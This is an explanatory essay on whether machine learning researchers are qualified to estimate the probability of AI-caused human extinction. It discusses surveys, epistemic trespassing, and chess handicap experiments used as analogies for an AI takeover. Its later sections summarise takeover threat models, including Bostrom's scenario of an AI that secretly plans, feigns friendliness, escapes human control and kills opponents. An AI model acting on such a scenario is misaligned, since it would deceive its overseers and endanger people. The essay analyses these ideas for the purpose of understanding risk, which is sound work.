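# Whether the probability of AI-caused extinction falls within machine learning expertise

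## What the extinction estimates say and who makes them

Artificial intelligence researchers often estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone. People in the field call this estimate p(doom), for "probability of doom", and published figures range from well under one per cent to near certainty. Many of the best-known estimates come from people trained in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs by having them learn from data. Yet most accounts of how AI could cause human extinction also depend on the biology of engineered viruses, who can launch nuclear missiles, and how quickly governments notice and respond to a danger. It is therefore fair to ask whether these estimates fall within the expertise of the people who give them, a question that made front-page news in September 2026.

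On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger considers today's chatbots a low risk. He worries about superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which he thinks could arise once AI systems start improving their own successors.

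Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and deep learning pioneer, told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He had earlier told CNN that such figures were wild guesses and gut feelings. Hinton is the most eminent scientist to vouch for the 10% figure, yet he agrees with critics such as Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, about how people arrive at it.

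### What a p(doom) claims

Every extinction estimate is the probability of a particular event, within a period of time and under certain conditions, but people giving one often leave out one or two of these details.

A p(doom) can refer to extinction, disempowerment or existential catastrophe, and the press mixes the three freely. Extinction is the death of all humans, though the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, counted any population below 5,000 as extinction. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they die. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it would include a world in which billions of people live under machines they cannot overrule. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) has extinction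 in its headline but quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which is disempowerment.

Some estimates described in similar terms are for events much milder than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks, and a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses between 2025 and 2030. They put the chance of such an outcome above 10% for 18 of the risks. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents this as a less alarming estimate than Hinton's, which is also 10%, although the two figures are for different events.

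Time spans are just as easy to misreport. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's span correctly in the body, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which shortens ten years to three or four. Other researchers choose different spans or none. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Hubinger alongside Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put extinction at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years on the strong condition that there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure is also conditional, at least as reported in Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), where the 10% applies to a future without proper safeguards.

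A hypothetical forecaster gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and a 10% chance within three. She thinks that if it arrived, there would be a 50% chance that humans would permanently lose control, and that half of those losses would end with everyone dead. For simplicity, this example assumes that the outcome follows immediately after the arrival.

| Question | Her answer |
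|---|---|
| Extinction within three years | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% |
| Extinction within ten years | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within ten years | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% |
| Extinction, if superintelligence arrives | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, if superintelligence arrives | 50% |

She has not changed her mind, and her p(doom) is between 2.5% and 50%. Hubinger and Irving may disagree by a factor of five or by much less, and it is unclear from their published statements which.

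### The surveys of AI researchers

People who give estimates in public are an unrepresentative sample. Irving gave his in a series of interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, conducted with current and former staff of the big AI companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the probability at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade concedes that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

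The closest thing to a cross-section of AI researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

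Grace and colleagues asked other respondents, picked at random, slightly different questions. They asked 661 people about the same outcome with human inability to control advanced AI as its only cause, and asked 655 the general question with a hundred-year limit. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general wording, 51% for the loss-of-control wording and 41% for the hundred-year wording. The time limit lowered the share, as it should. The loss-of-control wording should have lowered it too, because losing control is only one way AI could bring about the outcome, but the share rose. With groups of this size, the four-point rise may be partly chance.

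A fourth question, which nearly everyone answered, assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 16% to 9%, though one would expect higher numbers because the question granted the main precondition and the event was, if anything, broader. The format probably caused the drop, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes have less left for the last one. Either way, such a large shift between questions makes the mean an imprecise measure.

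Critics have objected to the survey's wording, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* did after the 2023 round. Others suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the second objection well. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, since such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. None of this makes the answers good forecasts, and Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, wants readers to treat them as rough estimates. She collects them mainly because people used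 to assume that no one working in AI was worried, which the surveys show is false.

AI Impacts collected the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, during the dispute over Hubinger's number. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 19,874 invitations, a 10% response rate and 1,580 respondents in the analysis. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. With the three versions pooled (1,489 answers), 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania puts the quartiles at 1%, 10% and 25%, and the upper two fit Portfolio's shares. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That slightly overstates the disagreement, since three quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, but the survey does not give non-experts a number they can rely on.

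The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion shifted less than that suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 about 47% of respondents across the three versions had already given 10% or more. A shift of four or five points in that share was enough to double the median, while the mean on the general question rose by only two points. The sample also probably under-represents the people who work on the most capable systems, because staff at the leading companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. The answers predate what alarmed Coxon and his colleagues in 2026.

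Who answers the question matters at least as much as how it is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and was asked nearly the same question, with the word "unimpeded" added. Kauk put the 2023 question word for word to 241 language models, which gave a median of 10%, with far less spread than the researchers. He thinks the models were largely repeating published polls, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to give an independent second opinion on the 10% estimate.

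Superforecasters and domain experts also supply estimates. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Domain experts have recognised work in the field a question belongs to, such as nuclear policy or virology. In the 2022 tournament, which compared the two groups, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

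### What machine learning researchers see of the chain

Machine learning researchers build, train and test AI systems. They learn how abilities grow with more data and computing power, how often a system does something its developers did not want, and how well the available tests catch it. Some of this bears directly on Hubinger's fear. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023, but still fail some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. People inside the companies see these abilities and failures first and in the most detail.

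AI researchers' forecasts are uneven even about AI's own progress. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. They also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. Many respondents seem to think technical knowledge matters a lot, since 55% said that other people's concerns about AI risk come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

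For AI to cause extinction, a good deal has to happen after the training run. Developers build a system far more capable than people. The system pursues something they did not intend, and their tests miss it. It escapes their control, or they hand over control because that is convenient or profitable. It then gains a means of killing on a global scale, such as a designed virus, a nuclear war that it provokes, or machines that take the land and energy people live on. Governments, armies and health services fail to stop it. Finally, the killing reaches everyone, including submarine crews and people on remote islands. The probability of each step depends on the earlier steps having happened, and an extinction estimate has to cover them all.

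The researcher has direct evidence on the first two links and some on the third. She probably knows no more than an attentive newspaper reader about how a virus spreads once countries close their borders, or whether a missile crew would act on a forged order. The public argument tends to be about these later links. The optimists cited by the Los Angeles Times hold that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, so the most dangerous attempts would be easy to stop. Hinton answers that an AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, could design viruses, and would have countless other ways to get rid of us. Both positions are partly claims about laboratories, factories and armies, which machine learning researchers do not study. They also depend on how far intelligence could make up for lacking such things, and nobody has yet had a superintelligence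 to study.

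## The case that most of the causal chain lies outside machine learning

Some critics argue that on the later links of the chain a machine learning researcher's opinion deserves no more weight than anyone else's. They usually say so in a sentence or two, to a reporter or in a column. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. For AI to kill everyone, a powerful system has to do more than escape its makers' control. Further steps in biology, weapons, logistics and politics have to succeed as well.
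2. Judging whether such a step would succeed takes the evidence and skills of the people who study it.
3. Skill in one field does not carry over to another without evidence that it does, and skill at training AI models is no evidence of skill in virology or nuclear strategy.
4. A machine learning researcher's probabilities for those steps are therefore a layman's.
5. Her overall number depends on those steps as much as on the ones she knows, so it is mostly a layman's judgment.

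The hypothetical forecaster in the previous section put the ten-year probability of extinction at 40% × 50% × 50% = 10%, where the last factor was the chance that everyone dies once humans have lost control. Suppose she works in machine learning and the first two figures come from her own research. Nothing she has learned from training models helps her estimate the last one, and her total depends heavily on it. The total would fall to 0.4% if people who understand epidemics, arsenals and food supplies put the last figure at 2%, and rise to 18% if they put it at 90%.

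### Who makes the argument

Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said in a CNN story carried by Scripps News in September 2026 that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons, or even worry about them. He accepts that AI makes threats such as nuclear war somewhat worse, but he thinks the danger comes from the weapons themselves rather than from an imagined future AI. The same story includes an example of the relevant knowledge from Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI. She points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, so Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to come in on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows that being offline does not fully protect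 a facility.

Lin's remark is an impression, but a short quiz on launch procedures for the researchers in AI Impacts' polls would test it. His own expertise also covers only part of the question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) weighs what machine learning could add to a nuclear arsenal, for instance in maintenance and planning, against the risks it would bring. States putting AI into their own weapons systems is a different problem from an AI trying to seize those weapons.

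Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, spoke to CNN about the idea that an AI could design a virus to kill everyone. He compares making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, because the temperature and the order of assembly must be right and one misplaced piece ruins the result. If this were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. He also says that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, but that laws and policing of the supply chains for materials have kept such weapons from becoming widespread.

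People learn these things at a laboratory bench or in export control, so Xing's examples support the premises well. They are weaker evidence that the risk is small. He concludes that the virus would more likely fail than work, but a person who puts extinction at 10% already thinks failure more likely. The record on chemical weapons covers only what humans with human abilities have managed.

A person can accept the argument about competence and still be worried. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses a point by Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. Marcus thinks Jacob Coxon exaggerated what AI will do soon, but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the leading companies plausible and disconcerting.

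Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, extends the argument to the social sciences. In a Star Tribune column written after Hinton left Google in 2023, he says that true expertise on AI's broader implications "does not lie with the AI experts themselves". He points to the pandemic, when he says public health experts dominated decisions without the training to weigh the harm to schools and the economy. He thinks nobody could work out how a large number of different AI systems would interact and keep one another in check, as decentralised human institutions do, without an advanced understanding of social and political science. These interactions are part of the causal chain, since losing control of one system need not end in catastrophe if others restrain it.

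Cowen goes further and says that outsiders are often closer to the truth than the specialists whose subject it is. His evidence is Einstein, who urged Roosevelt to build nuclear weapons in 1939 but by 1954 thought the world would be better off without them, a view most Americans do not share. One physicist is weak support for "often", and Cowen calls such judgments provisional.

Some scholars of politics and security have objected on similar grounds. In 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, calls the comparison with a nuclear attack misleadingly simple. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), from Georgetown University's Department of Government, sets aside whether advanced AI would do harm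 and examines the start of the causal chain, asking what people assume when they predict that AI will transform society at all. It finds disagreement over whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology, and whether innovation will keep outrunning the obstacles it meets. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, and they want philosophers and political theorists in the debate. They also criticise academics for tending to dismiss such questions when people in the tech industry raise them.

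Fisher and Severini concede that whether current methods will keep improving with scale is a highly technical question, and that outsiders have reason to defer to experts on it. Their argument is therefore stronger against forecasts for the end of the century than against an estimate like Evan Hubinger's, which covers ten years and depends more on trends that researchers can measure.

### Epistemic trespassing

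Philosophers have written about the premise that skill in one field does not carry over to another. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2019) defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser is an expert who passes judgment in another field without the evidence, the skills or both. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

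Most trespassing is harder to spot than Pauling's, because many questions do not belong to a single field. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it well takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction is at least as hybridized.

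Ballantyne argues that an expert who realises she is trespassing has a reason to be less confident, unless she has a good defence. One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology, but this fails for virology when the question is about a virus. Another is that her own field's evidence settles the matter by itself. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on something like this when he answers that the details don't matter because a self-improving AI would find methods beyond human imagination. Ballantyne doubts that such evidence is often available, since the trespasser would have to explain why informed people are still arguing.

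The most common defence is probably that clever people can apply their skills to other subjects. Psychologists have tested this for over a century, and Ballantyne's survey of their work is discouraging. Skills do transfer between very similar tasks. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light, for example, adapted faster than others when experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target. But skills often fail to transfer when the subject changes. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle about warfare. Professional historians showed partial transfer when given conflicting documents about a battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other places and periods, then high school students.

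If that pattern holds for AI researchers, they should be fairly good at judging whether a system could break into a laboratory's computers and much worse at judging whether a virus would keep spreading after countries close their borders. The best proof that their skill carries over would be a record of good judgments in the new field. Ballantyne compares an expert who trespasses on another field to a classical pianist who claims he can play bebop, and whom listeners should believe once they hear him play it.

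Trespassers can still respectably learn the other field, as Xing did, work with people from it who will test their answers, or limit themselves to conditional claims, which Ballantyne counts as part of an expert's own field. A machine learning researcher could say that a system of a certain capability could make a certain pathogen if virologists are right about what that takes, and leave virologists to judge that condition. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers can claim the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. By that standard, a researcher who gives a p(doom) should be able to say whose work on pandemics or nuclear war she took seriously and how it affected her estimate.

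### How a reader can choose between experts

A newspaper reader who comes across both Hubinger and Xing faces what the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), calls the novice's problem with two experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the reader might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. The arguments are hard for a novice to judge because many of their premises are technical. The other four kinds of evidence give the critics of p(doom) some support.

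Credentials certify that a person has mastered the methods of the field that awards them. Hinton's honours are excellent grounds for believing him about neural networks, but they are not evidence that he knows about epidemics.

Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems when they are not independent of one another. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. Learning that X believes it should multiply the odds a novice gives to H by

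P(X believes H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, given that H is false).

Learning that Y agrees should multiply them again by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This matters for the surveys in which AI researchers put the median risk at 5% or 10%. Many respondents have their own evidence about whether models misbehave in testing, but their views on whether an AI could wipe out humanity with a virus may largely repeat what they have read in the same places. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a survey of AI researchers mostly measures opinion within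 one field.

Interests can bias even sincere experts. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. It is harder to tell which way incentives push the staff of AI companies, because talk of extinction advertises how powerful their product is but also encourages governments to restrict it.

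Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice cannot check an astronomer's reasoning about an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place that day can see whether she was right. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked in the same way every year, so a reader can find out who has been good at them. Nobody can build a track record on extinction itself. A record of forecasting epidemics or wars would help with the later links in the causal chain, but a machine learning career does not normally provide one.

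### The same test for sceptics

The five premises don't apply only to machine learning. A virologist who rules out an engineered pandemic, or a strategist who rules out an AI takeover, without knowing what AI systems can do is also judging outside their expertise. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (2023), a post on an economics blog, puts the risk at "precisely zero" because a machine depends on a body that humans maintain and people can always pull the plug. That is a confident judgment about robotics, biology and how quickly people would react. Cowen is more careful, but he too predicts that even very impressive AI systems probably will not have all the skills needed to destroy or enslave humanity. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, he says flatly that he does not think the current path of AI poses an extinction risk. An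 economist has no special standing to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. Cowen partly admits this when he says that the debate is largely about people's starting assumptions and that the question of who is expert in judging those "isn't quite answerable".

Sceptics have track records too. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accused Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, of finding it implausible that AI would become more intelligent at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models since GPT-2 in 2019. Alexander is arguing against Pinker and is not a machine learning researcher, so his quotations are worth checking. But Goldman recommends track records as evidence, and if Alexander is right, Pinker's counts heavily against his judgment on the early links. People outside the companies have little other evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's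 *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* points out that most people cannot assess the most advanced systems themselves and must trust those who build them.

The symmetry also applies to individual links. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, told CNN that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. He finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into making and releasing a virus. Xing knows how hard the bench work is, but judging how much easier an AI adviser could make it requires knowledge of AI. The virus link is therefore hybridized, and a virologist judging it alone would also be trespassing. This weakens the argument's claim that the later links belong to other professions, though it gives machine learning researchers no better claim to judge them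 alone.

The argument also does not show that the probability is low. Ballantyne says that discovering a trespass is evidence about how a person reached a belief, and does not bear directly on whether the belief is true. The medical establishment dismissed Pauling's claims about vitamin C after studies found no such benefits; his being a chemist would not have refuted him. A reader who decides that Hubinger's 10% is mostly a layman's guess has a reason to trust the figure less, but the true figure could be higher. Concluding that the risk is negligible would be a new estimate, which would need as much biology, strategy, politics and machine learning behind it as Hubinger's.

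## The case that superhuman capability makes the other links irrelevant

Nate Soares has an answer to Herbert Lin and Eric Xing. In the CNN story that Scripps News carried, he said he fears an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it could start from almost nothing and end up with its own, or with something more advanced. He was not worried about an AI taking over existing nuclear weapons. If he is right, it hardly matters that AI researchers know little about missile silos or virology. A superintelligence with a reason to get rid of people would work out how to do it, and the probability of extinction would depend on whether somebody builds one and what goals it has, both of which machine learning researchers have a decent claim to judge.

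### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their fate now depends more on humans than on themselves, because humans are more intelligent. Bostrom thinks humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The machine would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough to take control of the world against all opposition.

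*Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, summarises how Bostrom thinks an AI could take over. He lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and making money. An AI that was good enough at AI research could give itself the others. In his scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of that work. It then makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

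Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The conclusion nearly follows from this definition, because an agent that beats everyone else put together at strategy, hacking and weapons research has more or less won already. The main uncertainty is whether any AI would reach that level, and how suddenly.

In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another member had quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give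 the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought it more likely that someone would confiscate a dominant company's assets by force than that the company would get away with stealing everyone else's.

The group also argued about precedents. Joshua Fox cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards brought diseases their opponents had no immunity to and that many local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, answered that an AI could use human allies too, for instance by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge. Fox's other example was the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most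 of its industry, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it. A historian of the conquest or of the Red Army could judge these exchanges better than a machine learning researcher could.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, attacks the comparison with animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he notes that brains grew much larger in the species that came before humans without bringing them comparable power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

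### The chess analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than Bostrom. In a review of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler summarizes its core claim as being that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, people will be unable to control it, and it will have a reason to kill everyone, be able to, and do so. The book's chapter "We'd Lose" covers the fight between humanity and a superintelligence.

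Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain how they can be sure of this without knowing how it would happen. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they write that nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, without being at least as good at chess. But anyone can predict that it will win. They expect that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict what they will do and easier to predict that they will get what they are after.

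This is a good answer to one common objection. A player who cannot say how she will lose to Stockfish should still expect to lose, so Soares's vagueness about the weapon does not show that there isn't one. But she can be confident because chess programs have been beating people for decades, and she can test this by playing one. Adler's other example, an ice cube that melts in a cup of water although nobody can predict how its molecules will move, is backed by well-tested physics. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against humanity, so confidence about the outcome has to come from reasons to think that contest resembles chess.

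### The three-factor formula

The argument shortens the causal chain to three factors. Let S be the arrival of superintelligence, and M its having goals that conflict with human survival. Then

P(extinction) = P(S) × P(M given S) × P(it succeeds given S and M).

Success here means that everyone dies, since an AI that took control and left people alive would have caused disempowerment. The formula also leaves out deaths that humans cause with AI, such as a war fought with AI weapons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides similar ground into six premises, but three factors are enough to show the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that the chance of success is close to 1. Suppose that P(S) is 0.5 and P(M given S) is 0.4:

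| Chance that it succeeds | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.99 = 19.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1% |

Two researchers who agree on every machine learning question could therefore give extinction probabilities that differ by a factor of 20. A researcher who thinks 0.99 and 0.05 are equally likely to be right should use their average, 0.52, which gives 10.4%. Of that, 9.9 points come from the possibility that Soares is right about what intelligence can achieve in the physical world. No experiment on an AI model has measured that part, even though the researcher might report her 10% as a finding about AI.

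The best reason to think an AI would have a high chance of success is that it would need only one method to work. If it had ten independent methods with a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If virologists and nuclear strategists ruled out two of the ten, the chance would fall only to 83%. This is roughly what Soares means when he treats the details as unimportant.

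But the methods are unlikely to be independent. Most of them require the AI to get hold of laboratories, factories or weapons before people notice and stop it. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, its chance of succeeding by any of those methods could not exceed 50%, however many there were. Experts on the later links could therefore do more by looking for an obstacle that all the methods share than by looking for a flaw in each.

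### Playing without a queen

Chess players both know the rules, see the whole board and start with the same pieces, so only skill separates them. An AI that had just escaped from its makers would start with no army, farms or power stations, against billions of people who have all three. But the AI might be able to invent new technology to use against them, whereas chess players cannot add new pieces to the game.

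In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish with some of the engine's pieces removed. Titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1,100, compared with about 2,850 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and about 3,550 for Stockfish 14. The rating formula gives such a player roughly a one in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish in an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about 90% of the time by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. Trading increases the amateur's lead in proportion. By the usual count, the amateur starts with 39 points of material against 30, and has 27 against 18 once all the bishops and knights are gone. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed some 30 more games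 to get a win.

The experiment was a response to Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos and had compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Titotal thinks there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

Later results are less comforting. Stockfish is not designed for handicap games, but volunteers have since built versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, that are. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a human now needs to be close to International Master strength, typically a rating around 2,400, to break even in blitz (games of a few minutes) when the engine gives up its queen. In Jerusalem, strong club players and masters played slow games, with prize money, against an engine that started without a rook. The engine won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. No human won with less than 97%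 accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

Grandmasters have struggled too. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. He drew with an extra queen, in games even faster than blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to outscore the engine over 30 consecutive games in which it started without its queen and the human without a knight. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest speed offered, and only Jeffery Xiong, another of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize, by 20 games to 14.

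Some sceptics underestimated how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would have a rating of about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster "should reliably crush" it. The Leela results suggest a rating hundreds of points higher in blitz, though Leela is a different engine and was trained to play without its queen.

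The handicaps still work, and they work much better when the weaker player has time to think. Starting without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. If chess is any guide to an AI takeover, how much warning people get could matter as much as how clever the AI is.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes debates like this one as layers of arguments, replies and replies to those replies. He says he is far too uncertain to press a position of his own, but he wants people who dismiss the risk to get past the first layer. On chess, the later layers partly support both sides. A big enough advantage in skill makes up for a great deal of missing material, but not for an unlimited amount. Players know roughly how much because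 the Leela bots have played more than a million handicap games. Nobody can run similar trials to measure how much intelligence makes up for a weaker army.

The real world is also far less predictable than chess, and people disagree about whether this favours the more intelligent side. Titotal thinks secrets, betrayal and new technology help it. A reader of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* on the forum LessWrong argued that under great uncertainty, an intelligence advantage helps only on average over a long time, and might not decide a single struggle for world domination. A very clever meteorologist, for example, would find it hard to beat a layman at a single forecast of the weather a year ahead. In a discussion at the newsletter Understanding AI, someone answered a similar point by noting that the plasma in fusion reactors is chaotic, but control systems that are not very smart keep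 it in place because they are very fast. Another participant granted this but still thought Yudkowsky overstates what unlimited intelligence could do. Plasma physicists and control engineers would be useful in that discussion.

### Capability and power

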